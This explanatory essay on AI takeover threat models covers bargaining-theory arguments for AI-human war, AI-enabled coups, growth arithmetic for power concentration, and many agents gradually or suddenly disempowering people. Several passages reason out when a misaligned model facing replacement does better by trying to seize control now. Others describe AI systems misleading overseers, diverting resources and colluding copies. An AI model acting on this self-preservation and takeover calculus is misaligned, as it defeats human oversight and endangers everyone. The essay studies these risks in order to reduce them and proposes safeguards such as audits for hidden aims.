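Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to a fight. Salib and Goldstein suggest letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides gain from trade. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6, an AI at peace would do worse by attacking, since an attack is worth only 5. Peace would then be stable as long as each side expected the other to keep it.

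Such a peace seems unlikely to survive a rapid change in power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard theory of war, in which two sides may fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Suppose people would win a conflict today with 90% probability, and each side would lose a tenth of everything at stake by fighting. People could expect $0.9 - 0.1 = 80\%$ from fighting now. If their chance of winning will fall to 40% next year, the AI could then expect $0.6 - 0.1 = 50\%$ from fighting and wouldn't settle for less, which would leave people with at most 50%. The AI could promise today to accept a smaller share, but nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was stronger. People would therefore have a reason to attack now, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to attack first.

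This problem gets worse the faster AI capabilities grow, so hyperbolic growth would be especially dangerous. Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how quickly they improve. An AI that needed human workers to run power stations and make chips would gain little by defeating them, but this restraint would weaken as robots took over the work.

Early misaligned systems might be under particular pressure, because developers replace their models so often. Suppose a model gives itself a 5% chance of seizing control today. In a year it would have a 40% chance, but it expects only a one in ten chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it

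$$0.1 \times 0.4 = 4\%$$

so it does slightly better by trying now. If its successor will have different goals, and being replaced is as bad for it as being caught, it has almost nothing to lose.

This applies only to a model that cares what happens after it is replaced. A model whose successor would share its goals could wait, and one that could influence its successor's training might do that instead. Developers could also make waiting more attractive, for example by promising to preserve old models or give some weight to what those models wanted.

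A weak system that acts too early would probably fail, and its failure could be the clearest possible warning. But many companies train models, and 20 independent attempts with a 5% chance each would give

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

as the chance that at least one succeeded. People would have to learn enough from the early failures to make the later attempts much less likely to work.

### When people hold the lead

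Suppose everyone avoided goal-directed AI, and one company's oracle became far better than any other. The oracle would have no goals of its own to pursue with that lead, but the people who ran it would, and they could use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They might ask it for new weapons, unknown flaws in military software or a plan for winning over the army.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that obstacle. The three researchers are most concerned about AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

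The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million, Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*. A leader has to persuade a workforce like that to take part, or at least not to object. A military coup may need far fewer people. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene, so control of a modest number of military robots might be enough. An actor with a large lead in hacking could also disable a country's military AI or turn it against the government.

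Seizing one government wouldn't amount to controlling the future, because other countries would remain. Hadshar also considers whether a country or company could simply become richer than the rest of the world combined. No country now earns more than a quarter of world income. Suppose one that earned exactly a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%. It would reach 99% of world income after

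$$\frac{\ln(99 \div \tfrac{1}{3})}{\ln(1.30 \div 1.03)} \approx 24 \text{ years}$$

If it doubled its income every year instead, it would take less than nine years. Either way, it would have to keep its technology to itself for years while every other country could see what was happening. That is possible but seems much harder than winning a short race.

Agents would make it easier for people to seize power, as they would with other kinds of misuse, because they could carry out plans that an oracle's owners would still need people to carry out. Here, though, the harmful goal would belong to the people giving the orders, so training agents to follow their operators more faithfully would make the danger worse. Agents would need to refuse some orders, such as to arrest the members of a parliament.

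Some safeguards would help against both people and AI trying to seize control. An agent secretly loyal to its company's chief executive behaves much like an agent with a secret goal of its own, so an audit for hidden aims could reveal either. Hadshar thinks such audits are quite tractable, although anyone already in charge might be able to cancel them.

### Many agents and no single leader

Gradual progress makes it less likely that one agent will defeat everyone else, but many agents could still prevail together. In 2021 remarks quoted by AI Impacts, Christiano, who expects slow progress, described the future as a compromise between what people want and what AI systems want. He said that if the systems are much more competent, the compromise "may not be very favorable to humans".

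People could lose control to AI agents even if the agents didn't conspire and none had a decisive advantage. Suppose thousands of companies use agents that each try to gain a little money and influence for their own ends, and that break rules only when they expect to get away with it. People could end up with a small share of the world's wealth and little say in how the world is run. This resembles the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, except that these agents would be working against their owners.

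People could also lose control suddenly. In a 2023 passage that AI Impacts quotes, Ajeya Cotra imagined a world where AI advisers and employees make most business, government and military decisions, and people approve them without really understanding them. If those systems had aims of their own, they could mislead people, divert resources and eventually seize control openly. Christiano suggested in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a war or natural disaster might trigger this. A few automated systems would fail under the strain, and others could then do better by ignoring people too. This could happen without any one system having been ahead of the rest.

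Agents with different goals would also have reasons to oppose each other. One that wanted more paperclips would gain nothing if another filled the world with staples. It might do better to report the other's plans to people, especially if they rewarded it for doing so. Suppose 1,000 agents know about a plot, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is

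$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

The chance that nobody reports the plot depends heavily on how independent the agents are, and it could be as high as 99% if they are copies of one model and respond in the same way. The Hugging Face attackers were mostly copies of one research model, and they helped each other even when an individual agent had nothing to gain. Agents from different developers might be more independent, though similar training could give them similar habits. An economy with thousands of agents but only three or four underlying models might therefore have far fewer potential informers than it seems to.
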